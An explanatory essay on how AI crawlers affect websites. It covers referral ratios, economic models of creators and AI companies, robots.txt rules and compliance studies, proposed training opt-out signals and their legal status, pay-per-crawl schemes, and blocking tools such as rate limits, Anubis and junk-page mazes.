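The ratios can change quickly. Anthropic's fell as its chatbot, Claude, began linking to more sources, though lighter crawling may also have contributed. Perplexity's rose because its crawling grew much faster than the visits it sent. Schwartz reports that even Google's ratio rose from about 3 to 30 in early 2025 and fell back by July. So one month's ratio doesn't reliably predict what a site will get back next year.

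Some changes in these ratios don't reflect changes in how many visitors the companies send. OpenAI's ratio more than doubled between September and October 2026, mostly because ChatGPT's links stopped passing the Referer header. SEOmator could still recognise these visitors on its own site because ChatGPT also adds a tag to the address. In the week that began on September 27, 120 of the site's 444 ChatGPT visits carried the header, compared with 5 of 291 two weeks later. Visits from ChatGPT in October as a whole were 48% higher than in September.

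Cloudflare also misses visits from Claude's app, which sends no referrer header, and Belson and Rhea believe other companies' apps behave the same way. Nor can it count a reader who sees a shop's name in an answer and types in the address a week later. For these reasons, PPC Land calls the published ratio an upper bound on the real one. That is true only if Cloudflare sees all of a company's crawling, because a crawler that hides its identity would make the published ratio too low.

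A site owner can use the ratio to compare the cost of crawling with the income it brings. At 100 kilobytes a page and 9 cents a gigabyte, October's figures imply that bandwidth costs about 0.4 cents for each visitor from Anthropic and 3.6 cents for each from Perplexity. A site that earns half a cent a visit would roughly break even on Anthropic's visitors and lose about 3 cents on each of Perplexity's.

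However, the ratio doesn't measure how many visits a site has lost. If Google halved both its crawling and the visits it sent, its ratio would still be 3.8, but the site would get half as many visits from Google. Google still supplies most referrals (91% in Cloudflare's October data), so for most sites a small change in clicks from Google matters more than a large change in a chatbot's ratio.

ChatGPT sends sites few visits relative to its search volume. Shi and colleagues cite OpenAI's report in November 2026 that this volume had reached a fifth of Google's. ChatGPT's share of the referrals Cloudflare counted peaked in July at 0.9%, about a hundredth of Google's share. On these figures, ChatGPT sends about a twentieth as many visits per search as Google does. If Cloudflare missed half of the visits ChatGPT sent, the fraction would be about a tenth.

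### When people stop asking in public

Some sites need visitors because the visitors write the content. On Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, one person's question and another's reply become a page that later readers can find. A programmer who asks ChatGPT instead gets an answer that nobody else can read.

*Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* (Noroozian, Aldana and colleagues, 2025) summarises a 2024 paper by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues that measured this effect. Six months after ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by 25% relative to similar sites in Russia and China, where ChatGPT wasn't officially or readily available. The comparison controls for changes that affected programmers everywhere. Some programmers in Russia and China probably used ChatGPT anyway, which would make the estimate too low.

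*Market Design for AI*, a 2026 economics paper, cites three studies of Stack Overflow, the latest from 2025, as evidence that the site's traffic declined significantly after chatbots spread. Some of the questions people no longer post there are no loss to the public, since many beginners ask things the site has already answered. But new programming tools create new problems, and if people solve those only in private chats, later readers and AI models have no public answer to use.

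The increase in Reddit comments suggests that discussion sites won't all decline. A summary that links to a forum can bring in new members, and people who get bicycle specifications from a chatbot may still want other people's opinions on which bicycle to buy.

### When a site is still worth running

An owner has reason to keep a site open while

value of visits + reputation + pleasure > hosting + defence + lost sales

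Each term is a monthly amount of money, so pleasure is what the owner would pay for the enjoyment of running the site. Lost sales are what the owner gives up by leaving the text free, such as subscriptions or guidebook sales. To keep publishing new pages, the owner must also cover the cost of writing them.

The same fall in visits can affect two sites very differently. Suppose a site funded by advertising earns half a cent per visit and spends $700 a month on writers and $100 on its server. Suppose also that a hobbyist who writes about old bicycles pays $10 a month for hosting, values each visit at 2 cents, and values the pleasure of writing at $30 a month.

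| Per month | Advertising site | Hobby site |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 200,000 | 1,000 |
| Value of those visits | $1,000 | $20 |
| Pleasure | $0 | $30 |
| Costs, including writers | $800 | $10 |
| Net value | $200 | $40 |
| Net value after visits fall by 30% | −$100 | $34 |
| The same, with $50 more for hosting and defence | −$150 | −$16 |

The advertising site can't keep paying its writers after visits fall by more than 20%. But its old pages still bring in $700 a month and cost $100 to serve, so the owner can dismiss the writers and leave the site online. A count of closed sites would miss this loss, because the pages remain public while they slowly go out of date.

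The hobbyist would carry on even with no readers, because the pleasure of writing is worth more to them than the hosting costs. An extra $50 a month to cope with crawlers would be a bigger threat than losing every visitor. Other hobbyists write mainly to be read and get most of their benefit from visits, and these are the people Schneier and Donath had in mind. If the first hobbyist's $50 benefit came entirely from readers, the site would stop being worth its $10 cost once visits fell by 80%.

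Other site owners don't need visits in the same way. A plumber benefits if a chatbot recommends the business and the customer phones without opening the website. A writer who sells a walking guidebook may lose more, because an AI answer based on free sample pages can replace a sale as well as a visit.

### A model of sharing work with a platform's AI

Owners also respond to one another's decisions. *Strategic Content Creation with GenAI* (Keinan and Ben-Porat, 2025) uses game theory to model a platform such as YouTube, which hosts people's work and also runs an AI that recombines it. The platform first announces what fraction of its AI income it will pay to creators who share their work with the AI. Each creator then decides how good to make their work and how much of it to share. Visitors divide their attention between the creators and the AI in proportion to quality.

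Let x be one creator's quality and s the fraction of their work that they share. X is the total quality of all human work, S is the total quality of the shared work, and α measures how well the AI turns shared work into its own. If the platform pays out a fraction ρ of its AI income, the creator's share of all the income from visitors is

x(1 + ραs) / (X + αS)

Sharing brings the creator a payment, which raises the top of the fraction. It also improves a competitor, which raises the bottom. The payment is worth more than the lost attention when

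ρ > x / (X + α × the work that others share)

A creator therefore does best by sharing either everything or nothing. Suppose 20 creators each produce work of quality 1, α is 0.5 and the platform pays out 6% of its AI income. If nobody shares, each creator gets 1/20, or 5%, of total income. But 6% is above the threshold for sharing whatever the others do, so they all share, and each gets 1.03/30, or 3.43%. A creator who withdrew alone would get only 1/29.5, or 3.39%, because the AI would still have everyone else's work.

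Keinan and Ben-Porat compare this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leaves everyone worse off. Large creators have more bargaining power. A creator who produced half of the total quality would refuse to share for less than 40% of the AI income, even if everyone else had agreed.

This example holds quality fixed, but in the full model creators also produce less when they earn less, which brings the platform fewer visitors. The platform may therefore choose to pay more than the minimum needed to make everyone share. If it pays nothing, all creators withhold their work. Under the cost assumptions the paper examines, even a small payment is enough to make them all share when there are many creators.

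These results depend on two assumptions. The first is that only human work attracts visitors to the platform, so the platform suffers if creators cut back. The second is that the AI gets only the work that creators agree to share. On the open web, a crawler can take a page without the owner's agreement unless the owner manages to block it, so a small site may not receive even the low payment in the model.

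### A model with one AI company buying

*Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026) models a market where an AI company has to buy its training material. The company sets each creator a price per unit of effort, and the creators then choose how much effort to put in. In the model, the company can check that effort through the quality of the work. The company uses the work to make its answers more accurate, which brings in more revenue.

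If creators work only for payment, they will make no effort when an AI company can take their work for free. But a hobbyist who writes about bicycles would keep writing, and a plumber who wanted customers might too.

More surprisingly, creators still do too little when the company must pay. Suppose effort h costs a creator ch²/2, where c is a constant. At a price p per unit of effort, the creator keeps working until one more unit would cost more than it earns, which happens at h = p/c. To get effort h, the company must therefore offer ch per unit and pay ch² in total, twice what the work cost the creator.

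For a highly original creator, each unit of effort adds roughly the same value to the AI, say 1. If h units of effort cost the creator ch²/2, society gains most when h − ch²/2 is highest, at h = 1/c. The company has to pay ch per unit to get that effort, so its profit is h − ch², which is highest at h = 1/(2c). It therefore buys half the ideal amount, because buying less lowers the price it pays for every unit.

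Creators whose work is much like others' put in closer to the amount of effort that would be best for society. In a very large market of similar creators, they put in about 79% of that ideal amount. A tenth report of the same event adds little, so the ideal effort per creator is already low, and the company has less to gain by reducing it. Original creators' effort falls further below the ideal, which Dai and colleagues call an "originality penalty", though the company doesn't necessarily pay them a lower price.

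In a second version of the model, time passes and creators use the AI to help them write. As the AI improves, ordinary creators rely on it more and their work becomes more alike, so the company will pay less for it. Original creators may then leave for better-paid work. If they all leave, the AI's accuracy can't rise above a fixed ceiling, however much similar material the company buys. Dai and colleagues call this the "curse of precision" because a good AI can discourage the work that would improve it further.

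This depends on the company paying everyone the same price, which it does because it can't tell in advance whose work is original. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that if it could tell, it could keep paying original creators well and they wouldn't leave. They also assume the company considers only immediate profit. A company that planned further ahead might pay more now to keep original creators.

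As a remedy, they propose an intermediary that bargains for all the creators together and pays each according to what their work contributes. In the model, this restores the ideal amount of effort, but only if the intermediary knows how much each creator contributes. That would be hard to establish for millions of small websites, many of which repeat facts that an AI company can find elsewhere.

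## Asking crawlers to stay out, or to pay

Site owners who get too little back from AI companies can add a few lines to robots.txt, at no cost, asking the companies' crawlers to stay away. But these lines address crawlers by name, and owners can no longer tell from a crawler's name everything the company will do with their pages.

### How a crawler reads the file

RFC 9309, the standard by Koster and colleagues, divides a robots.txt file into groups. Each group consists of one or more User-agent lines, which name crawlers, followed by the rules for those crawlers. A crawler that follows the standard looks for its own name and obeys the rules in that group. If several groups name it, it combines their rules. It uses the group whose User-agent line is an asterisk only if no group names it, and if that group is missing too, it may fetch everything.

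This can catch out an owner who adds a rule for one crawler:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /archive/

User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /photos/
```

The owner presumably wants GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, to avoid both folders. But GPTBot follows only the group that names it, so it may copy the whole archive unless the owner repeats the archive rule there. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2024) also found simpler mistakes, such as a path without its opening slash, in the files of about 1% of the popular sites it examined.

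Under the standard, a crawler that requests robots.txt and gets an error code in the 400s, such as "404 Not Found", may fetch anything on the site. A firewall that answers the request with "403 Forbidden" therefore permits the crawler to fetch everything else. If the crawler gets a code in the 500s, as it might from an overloaded server, it must stay away completely, though after about 30 days it may treat the file as missing. Crawlers may also reuse a saved copy of the file for a day, so a new rule can take that long to work.

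### Too many names

The large AI companies give their training crawlers, search crawlers and fetchers separate names. OpenAI's are GPTBot, OAI-SearchBot and ChatGPT-User, and Anthropic has a similar set of three. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, 2026) explains that site owners can in principle let their sites appear in a company's AI search results and still refuse to let the company train on them.

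A site owner has to know a crawler's name to write a rule against it. Liu and colleagues tracked 24 crawler names in 2024, three of which had no documented purpose. Documentation can also be wrong. Meta's documentation listed Meta-ExternalFetcher as the name of the program that opens pages for its chatbot's users, but Meta used two other names in the researchers' tests, so a rule against the documented name would have had no effect.

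Some of the names, such as "Google-Extended", don't belong to a crawler. Googlebot collects pages for both Google's search engine and its AI models, so a site whose owner asks Googlebot to stay out may disappear from search results. Google therefore lets owners write a rule for Google-Extended instead. Googlebot still copies the pages, but Google promises not to use them for certain AI purposes.

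*IAB AI-CONTROL Workshop Report* (Nottingham and Krishnan, 2026) describes a September 2024 meeting where engineers, publishers, AI companies and campaigners discussed this system. Publishers had to look up each AI company's rules, then keep watching for new companies and changed policies. One participant remarked that "robots.txt is broken and we broke it". A site owner can avoid this work with an allowlist, which refuses every crawler except a few named ones, but this also excludes archives, researchers and new search engines the owner has never heard of.

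### Which crawlers comply

Liu and colleagues set up two small websites and monitored them from September 2024 to March 2025. One site's robots.txt file disallowed all crawlers with a wildcard, and the other's disallowed AI crawlers by name. Nine AI crawlers visited without prompting from the researchers. Seven obeyed robots.txt, including crawlers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Apple and Amazon. ByteDance's Bytespider read the file and ignored it. ChatGPT-User visited once without reading it, but complied when the researchers asked ChatGPT to open their pages.

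Smaller operators did much worse. ChatGPT's app store offered third-party tools that could fetch web pages, and the researchers traced these to 23 crawlers. Only one complied with robots.txt. Twenty never requested the file, one usually didn't, and one requested it incorrectly because of a bug.

Some companies, including Meta and Perplexity, ignore the file on principle when a person has asked for the page, while OpenAI chose to comply. The standard doesn't make clear whether a program that opens one page for one person is a robot. Masnick's objection to walls applies to these programs, so he and a publisher could disagree about whether the same request broke a rule.

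Kim and colleagues tested whether bots obey robots.txt by changing the files on their own servers. Mehri and colleagues report that compliance in this test varied between kinds of bot and fell as the rules became stricter. Operators may weigh how much content they would lose by complying, since a rule against one folder excludes little and a complete ban excludes the whole site. Owners whose servers can't handle the crawler traffic need the strictest rule, which bots were least likely to follow.

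These tests can assess only bots that identify themselves. The large companies' named crawlers have a fairly good record, but that record doesn't include scrapers that pose as ordinary readers on home connections.

### Owners who can't edit the file

Many small sites belong to people who have never seen their robots.txt. Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 artists, mostly professionals, and 59% had never heard of it. After reading a short explanation, 75% of that group said they would probably use it, though 77% doubted that AI companies would respect it. Of the 38 artists who already knew about robots.txt and had their own websites, 27 had never used it to refuse crawlers, most often because they didn't know how.

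The researchers then looked at 1,182 artists' websites, over three quarters of which ran on eight hosting services. Only one service, Wix's paid plan, let customers write their own robots.txt rules. None of the artists on that plan had done so, and the researchers found the editor confusing when they tried it. Squarespace offered a switch to opt out of AI crawling, which 49 of its 293 artists (17%) had turned on. Squarespace told them "your site won't be scanned to train AI models", but the switch only edits robots.txt, which crawlers can ignore.

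The gap between 75% and 17% probably exaggerates how many artists fail to act on their wishes. The survey reached people through artists' own networks, and 83% of respondents had already taken steps against AI, so they may have been unusually worried. The host's default settings made a bigger difference than anything the artists did. Every Carbonmade site in the sample refused two AI crawlers because Carbonmade did so for all its customers, while no Wix site in the sample refused them.

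### One signal for every AI company

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards, set up a group called AI Preferences nearly two years ago. Its members want owners to state what companies may do with a page, so that they no longer have to list crawlers. The group has adopted two drafts. Keller and Thomson (2026), in *AI Preference Vocabulary*, define the uses that an owner can accept or refuse. Illyes and Thomson (2026), in *AI Preference Attachment*, specify how to attach those choices to a page, either in the server's reply or in robots.txt:

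```
User-Agent: *
Allow: /
Content-Usage: train-ai=n
```

Here the owner lets every crawler fetch every page but asks companies not to train AI on them.

Agreeing on the vocabulary has been harder. According to *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026), the group has nearly agreed on what counts as AI training and has provisionally agreed on search, but it is still arguing about the uses in between, such as looking up pages to answer a chatbot user's question. Owners' wishes can also be impossible to carry out. Nottingham and Krishnan describe an owner who permits only non-commercial use. A trained model draws on everything it learned each time it runs, so it can't exclude that owner's pages when it serves a paying customer. The company would have to leave the pages out of its training data or train a separate model for every combination of conditions.

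On October 30, 2026, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic backed a narrower signal that covers only training. Kelley, in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, proposes that owners write an ordinary robots.txt group but put a purpose where the crawler's name would go. Kelley works at Anthropic. His example appears in the report by Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*:

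```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

The owner asks all participating companies not to train on anything on the site except its press kit. Existing software can read this because the odd-looking name contains only characters that RFC 9309 allows, which are letters, underscores and hyphens. Sasson (2026) points out in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* that a Content-Usage line is harder to introduce because Google's software discards lines it doesn't recognise.

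The asterisk doesn't cover the new name. A site that already refuses all crawlers, or that names twenty AI bots one by one, has expressed no shared preference about training until its owner adds the new group. No company honoured the signal at the start of November, and their plans differ:

| Company | Start | Effect on site owners |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | February 1, 2027 | The NoArchive and NoCache tags stop working as an AI opt-out on March 1, 2027 |
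| Google | Early 2027 | An opt-out also keeps the site out of Gemini answers that cite web pages |
| OpenAI | "In the coming months" | No details yet |
| Anthropic | No date, but work has begun | No details yet |

Microsoft's change means that an owner who opted out years ago and then forgot about it will lose that protection without having done anything.

Google applies the signal to more than training. *Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that Google will treat it as a refusal of Google-Extended, which also governs whether its Gemini chatbot can look up a site and link to it. The walking club could keep those links by allowing Google-Extended separately, but that would apparently also withdraw its refusal of training at Google.

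Cooper directs the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology-policy centre. One of her two main reservations about Kelley's proposal is that it has no official standing. Anybody can submit such a draft to the IETF, which receives over 1,000 a year, and the AI Preferences group hasn't yet considered this one. She thinks the lack of official standing may not matter, because a signal that the four biggest companies obey could become the standard in practice.

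Her other point, which matters more to small sites, is that the signal doesn't cover search or, apart from Google's extra rule for Gemini, looking up pages to answer questions. Google and Microsoft run almost the entire search market and could have given sites an easy way to allow search but refuse training, but they didn't. Site owners can opt out of AI features in Google's search results separately, through Google's Search Console. So the new signal wouldn't have saved any of the visits that Wikipedia lost to AI Overviews.

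Asking AI companies not to train on a site's pages won't necessarily reduce the load on its server, because they can still fetch the pages for a search index and keep them out of the training data. On the sites that Known Agents tracks, AI companies crawl about as much for search as for training.

The owner also can't check whether a company trained a model on a copy of the site. If a crawler ignores a Disallow rule, its requests appear in the server's logs, but the logs don't show how the copy is used. At the 2024 workshop, participants said the most important reason for distrust was that there was no way to monitor compliance.

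### When a company has to listen

In the European Union, a signal to crawlers can have legal force. Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive allows anyone with lawful access to a work to copy it for text and data mining (automated analysis), unless the rightsholder has expressly reserved that use. For a public web page, the rightsholder can do this in machine-readable form. Liu and colleagues quote the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of general-purpose models to get the rightsholder's permission before mining a work reserved in this way.

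The EU also has a code of practice for such developers. It is voluntary, but Cooper notes that most of the largest American and European ones have signed it and so committed to follow machine-readable preferences. Google says the October signal is consistent with the code.

A small site would still struggle to enforce its refusal. The owner would first have to find out that a company had trained on the pages. Also, only the copyright holder has the right to refuse, and a forum's owner usually didn't write the posts. The AI Act requires only that an opt-out be made "in an appropriate manner", which leaves room to argue over which signals count.

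American copyright law has no equivalent opt-out. US courts are deciding whether training on copyrighted work is fair use, an exception that requires no permission. Liu and colleagues counted more than thirty lawsuits over AI and copyright. Ignoring robots.txt is impolite but not illegal, according to CJR's *Cloudflare Blocks AI Bots from Scraping Web Content Without Permission* (2025). A few of the surveyed artists hoped a written refusal might at least help as evidence in court. Singapore and Japan have changed their laws to permit more copying for computational analysis.

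Liu and colleagues expect more site owners to block crawlers if American courts side with the AI companies, because blocking would then be their only means of control.

### The case against giving sites a veto

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, argued in June 2026 that IETF work on preferences and on identifying bots endangers lawful crawling, such as that done for journalists' investigations of discrimination, the Internet Archive and price comparison. If preferences become legally binding in some countries, site owners there could forbid uses that the law has so far allowed without their consent. EFF considers the work on identifying bots more dangerous. The IETF's Web Bot Auth group is designing a way for bots to prove their identity cryptographically. This would help sites stop abusive bots, but it would also let them admit only approved bots and charge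 for access, which researchers, archivists and startups may be unable to afford.

EFF accepts that AI bots can cost sites money, but it objects to writing a particular business model into neutral technical standards.

Publishers reply that AI training, unlike search, brings them no readers in return, a point several participants made at the 2024 workshop. In CJR's article, Nicholas Thompson, chief executive of The Atlantic, complains about AI companies that built businesses "on training data that they never paid for".

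The workshop also produced a better argument for signals, based on EFF's own concerns. A publisher who can't refuse AI training without refusing other uses may block the whole crawler or put up a paywall, and then archives and search engines lose access too. Participants called this "collateral damage". If companies obeyed a precise signal, publishers would have less reason to block crawlers or put up paywalls.

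EFF's case is therefore weaker against the October signal than against a broad preference or an approved list of bots. The signal doesn't apply to people who archive a page or check its prices, because they aren't training a model. It could affect academics who train models on web text, although Article 3 of the EU directive lets research organisations mine works for scientific research even if the owner objects. But the AI Preferences group is still discussing categories well beyond training, which could affect the journalists and archivists in EFF's argument.

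### Putting a price on a page

Many site owners would accept crawlers that paid. *terms.txt* (2026), which proposes a system of consent and payment, argues that owners use robots.txt as a poor substitute for a licence. As evidence, it notes that GPTBot is the AI crawler that sites most often refuse by name and also the one they most often explicitly allow.

Really Simple Licensing, which a group of publishers and technology companies launched in September 2025, extends robots.txt with a link to a file of licence terms. A site owner can ask for attribution, a fee for each crawl, or a fee each time an AI uses the page in an answer. An associated organisation offers to negotiate for many sites together, as collecting societies do for musicians. This organisation resembles the intermediary that Dai and colleagues propose, and it has the same difficulty working out what each site contributed.

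Cloudflare announced its own system, pay per crawl, in July 2025. When a crawler requests a page, Cloudflare's server can reply with the code "402 Payment Required" and a price, and the crawler's operator agrees to pay or doesn't get the page. CJR describes it as an experiment in which the site's owner sets one flat price per request across the site and can let chosen crawlers in free.

How much a small site would earn depends mostly on how often AI companies visit it. Suppose that the hobby site and the advertising site from the earlier example each get two page views per visit, and that AI bots account for 10% of page views and people for 66%, as in the Known Agents data. Suppose also that crawlers copy all million pages of the code archive ten times a month. The prices are assumptions. A tenth of a cent is a fifth of what the advertising site earns from a human visit.

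| Site | AI requests a month | Income at 0.1 cents each | Income at 1 cent each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobby site, 1,000 visits | 300 | $0.30 | $3 |
| Advertising site, 200,000 visits | 60,000 | $60 | $600 |
| Code archive | 10,000,000 | $10,000 | $100,000 |

The hobbyist would get 30 cents a month at the lower price. Losing 30% of visits costs that site $6 a month, and even a cent per page wouldn't make up for it. To cover an extra $50 for hosting and defence, the hobbyist would have to charge nearly 17 cents a page. The advertising site would do better. At a cent per page it would get $600, twice what it loses when visits fall by 30%, but at the lower price it would get only $60, a fifth of the loss. Both sites would earn less if they let AI search crawlers in free in the hope of getting readers.

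The archive probably wouldn't receive most of this income, because a company that now takes a million old file versions for free is unlikely to pay $1,000 a month for them. It would probably stop crawling, which would solve the archive's problem without earning it anything. For a site with an overloaded server, a price may be more useful as a deterrent than as a source of income.

With a flat price, crawler operators also pay as much for filler as for the hobbyist's best article. If an AI page costs 0.2 cents to write and 0.1 cents to host, as in the earlier figures, three paid requests at the lower price would cover the expense. Spammers could then profit from crawlers without attracting any readers, unless the operators learned to judge pages before paying.

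### Who has been paid

The largest known payments come from negotiated licences. In May 2024 The Wall Street Journal, which News Corp owns, reported that News Corp's agreement with OpenAI could be worth more than $250 million over five years, in cash and credits for OpenAI's products. That would average about $50 million a year. News Corp has a large archive and lawyers to negotiate its use.

Such deals show up in robots.txt. Among about 40,000 consistently popular sites, Liu and colleagues found 484 that dropped their rules against GPTBot between August 2023 and October 2024. Many belonged to publishers that had announced agreements with OpenAI, including Condé Nast, Dotdash Meredith and Stack Exchange, the company behind Stack Overflow. Some agreements require OpenAI to link to the publisher's pages, which restores some of the lost visits. Stack Exchange made its agreement as a company,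 although volunteers wrote the answers on Stack Overflow.

Liu and colleagues found only hints of payment to smaller publishers. A few smaller news sites also dropped their rules against OpenAI's GPTBot, possibly because of private deals. But more than ten sites owned by the British publisher Future made the same change, and Future's chief executive said three months later that the company had no partnership with OpenAI. Removing the rule is therefore weak evidence that a publisher was paid.

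The total cost is probably not what stops AI companies from paying small sites. Paying a million sites $100 a year each, roughly the price of basic hosting and a domain name, would cost a company $100 million a year, twice the yearly average of the News Corp deal. The company would also have to choose the sites, find their owners and keep out spammers who set up sites to collect the money.

An AI company would also need a reason to pay. At the 2024 workshop, one company seemed unworried about site owners opting out because "there are plenty of tokens available" for training. Tokens are the pieces of text that models learn from. A hobbyist with the only good page on an obscure bicycle gear has something to sell, at least to a company that wants to answer questions about that gear. Most small sites repeat facts available elsewhere, so their owners have little to bargain with on their own.

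A site owner can sell access to a page only if they can also withhold it. Pay per crawl can charge a crawler that identifies itself accurately, but a scraper that passes for a human reader on a home connection gets the page for free.

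## Blocking crawlers by force, and the companies that do it

Site owners can also refuse crawlers' requests. The server, or a company that screens its traffic, has a fraction of a second to decide whether a request comes from a human reader or a crawler. The decision rests mainly on the sender's network address, the name the program gives and the pattern of its requests. Some crawlers disguise all three, so every defence lets some crawlers through and blocks some readers.

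### Counting requests and blocking addresses

A rate limit counts the requests from each network address and refuses any above a set number. Common web servers include this feature, and the owner can turn it on with a few lines of configuration. With a limit of 30 requests a minute, a crawler that sends five a second from one address gets a tenth of the pages it asks for. A rate limit does little against a scraper that spreads its requests over thousands of home connections.

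It also stops people who share an address. Schools, public hotspots and mobile networks often put many users behind one address, so forty pupils who open a page in the same minute would exceed the limit. A commenter on OSnews, a technology news site, raises this problem and also reports that Cloudflare regularly interrupts them when they open many tabs in quick succession.

Site owners can also block a list of addresses, or every address in a country. High Value Publishing, a podcast, suggests that local publishers consider blocking international traffic. A town newspaper has few readers abroad, but a block would shut out former residents living there and anyone on holiday. A block of this kind cut off Ott's site from several countries. Blocks are usually free to set up, but keeping the list current takes time because crawlers move to new addresses.

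PatronView's *99% of My Website Traffic Is Bots* (2026) describes a year of blocking crawlers from a 1.5-million-page database of charity donors. On one day, Chinese bots sent the site 3.6 million requests, about 42 a second and enough to copy every page twice. Amazon's AI search crawler was reading 117,000 pages a day and had never sent the site a visitor, so the owner blocked it. In the week the post appeared, bots loaded 214 pages for every page a person loaded.

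At that ratio, a filter that stops 99% of bot requests and wrongly stops 1% of human ones still lets through about two bot requests for every human request.

PatronView also uses a CAPTCHA, a test meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. Visitors solve 0.24% of them, and the owner takes this to mean that the bots don't try. But a reader who gives up counts the same as a bot, so the figure doesn't show how many readers the test drove away.

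### Making the visitor's computer solve a puzzle

Anubis, a free program that the programmer Xe Iaso released in January 2025, makes a visitor's browser do some computation, called proof of work, before it can load a page. Many open-source projects put Anubis in front of their code archives and wikis, where serving stored copies of pages doesn't help much.

The puzzle uses a hash function, which turns any text into a number that nobody can predict without doing the calculation. Anubis sends the browser a random piece of text. The browser adds a number to the end, computes the hash and repeats this with new numbers until the hash starts with enough zeros. Hashes are written in hexadecimal, which has sixteen digits, so each digit has a 1 in 16 chance of being zero. For d leading zeros,

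chance of success per attempt = 1/16^d

average number of attempts = 16^d

The server needs only one attempt to check the answer. It then gives the browser a cookie that serves as a pass and lasts a week by default.

The table uses assumed speeds of 20,000 attempts a second for an old phone, 500,000 for a recent laptop, and 5 million for one processor core in a data centre.

| Leading zeros | Average attempts | Old phone | Recent laptop | Data-centre core |
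|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 65,536 | 3.3 seconds | 0.13 seconds | 0.013 seconds |
| 5 | 1,048,576 | 52 seconds | 2.1 seconds | 0.21 seconds |
| 6 | 16,777,216 | 14 minutes | 34 seconds | 3.4 seconds |

These times are averages. About one in twenty attempts at the puzzle takes at least three times as long, so with four zeros some people with old phones would wait ten seconds. Readers who have turned JavaScript off can't solve the puzzle.

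The puzzles cost a crawler almost nothing. It can solve one and reuse the pass to copy the whole site, while a reader who wants a single page has to do the same work. Even if the crawler had to solve a new puzzle for every page, a million pages would cost it only 15 cents at four zeros, assuming a core costs 4 cents an hour. At six zeros they would cost $37, but the old phone would need 14 minutes to open the first page. No setting is both expensive for a data centre and tolerable on an old phone, because the data centre is 250 times as fast.

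The security researcher Tavis Ormandy published this criticism in August 2025. He estimated that in six minutes a free cloud server could solve a puzzle for every one of the roughly 11,500 sites then using Anubis.

Operators reply that Anubis reduced the load anyway. In March 2025 an administrator at GNOME, which makes desktop software for Linux, reported about 81,000 requests in two and a half hours, of which 3% got past the puzzle. About nine requests arrived each second, and about one every four seconds got through. On the four-worker server in the earlier queue example, the load would fall from 2.25 times capacity to 0.07 times. Administrators of ScummVM, a project that keeps old adventure games playable, also credited Anubis with rescuing their websites from a flood of requests.

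Ormandy and the operators can both be right, because many crawlers only download a page's text and never run its code, so they fail however easy the puzzle is. Anubis apparently works mostly as a test of whether the visitor runs JavaScript, and a much easier puzzle would stop nearly as many crawlers without making people with old phones wait. That protection lasts only until crawler operators adapt. In August 2025 Codeberg, a nonprofit that hosts open-source code, reported that crawlers had started solving the puzzles.

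### Mazes of junk pages

Some site owners would rather waste a crawler's time than block it. Ingram's *Does Cloudflare want to protect the web or control it?* describes Iocaine, an open-source program that sends suspected AI crawlers into a maze of nonsense pages that link only to more nonsense.

To tell crawlers from people, the owner of a maze can use a list of known crawlers or a link that people can't see but a program will follow. The method works best on crawlers that follow every link without checking the content. Hidden links can also catch people, since screen readers may read them aloud to blind users unless the owner marks them correctly. If a search engine's crawler enters the maze, the search engine may treat the site as full of spam.

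Generating nonsense pages takes little computation, but the site owner still has to send them. A crawler that spends a month in the maze, fetching five 10-kilobyte pages a second, downloads about 130 gigabytes. At 9 cents a gigabyte, that costs the owner almost $12, more than the hobbyist in the earlier example pays for hosting. Refusing a request uses far less bandwidth, so a maze makes sense mainly for owners who have cheap bandwidth and also want to spoil the crawler's data.

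### Leaving it to a content delivery network

A content delivery network can combine all these methods and apply them before a request reaches the owner's server. It can also compare traffic across sites. An address that opens three pages on the walking club's site looks normal, but a company that filters traffic for millions of sites can notice that the same address opened three pages on each of 10,000 others.

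Network-level blocking can also stop programs that openly disregard robots.txt. *Complete Reference On Allowing & Blocking LLM Crawlers* (Fox, 2026) reports that most programs that fetch pages at a user's request ignore the file, so an owner who wants to keep them out has to block them at the server or the network.

Cloudflare offers basic filtering for free. In exchange, the site owner lets the company decrypt and inspect every visit, and can't fully check its decisions. One commenter on Techdirt says a news site mistook his grandparents for bots even though they had never changed their browser's settings. They didn't know what to do and stopped using the site. Site owners rarely hear from readers who are wrongly blocked, because those readers can't open the contact page either.

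Site owners can also misjudge what they are blocking. IBM's *Cloudflare wants to save the internet from the risks of "zero-click" content* quotes a warning that Cloudflare's AI blocking is "a bit dangerous for sites that don't understand the implications". Techdirt cites a search consultant whose employer had been blocking Common Crawl's crawler for years and wondered why an AI service recommended obscure competitors but left out the company's own leading brand.

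Even professional publishers don't expect to block every crawler. The National Association of Broadcasters' guide *Automated Bot Crawling Management* (2026) recommends several layers of defence and warns that legitimate and malicious crawlers are hard to tell apart. *Publishers are fighting the wrong battle against AI* (Pachal, 2026) concludes that "the bots are winning", based on a report by TollBit. TollBit builds systems for AI crawlers to pay publishers, so it benefits if blocking looks hopeless.

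### A local newsroom learns to block

Bay City News, a nonprofit newsroom in the San Francisco Bay Area, publishes LocalNewsMatters.org. Its staff reviewed the site's readership every week but couldn't see many of the scrapers, because Google Analytics misses visitors that don't run JavaScript.

Bay City News Labs, the newsroom's technology project, planned instead to look at the requests reaching its hosting servers, then work with Cloudflare and Newspack, its publishing system, to decide which bots to admit. When it started tracking AI bots in July, it found that people clicked through from chatbots' summaries 0.7% of the time, compared with 1.2% for Google's search results. The newsroom thought the chatbot rate was as low as it had feared, though it was more than half of Google's. These rates don't measure how many readers each source sent.

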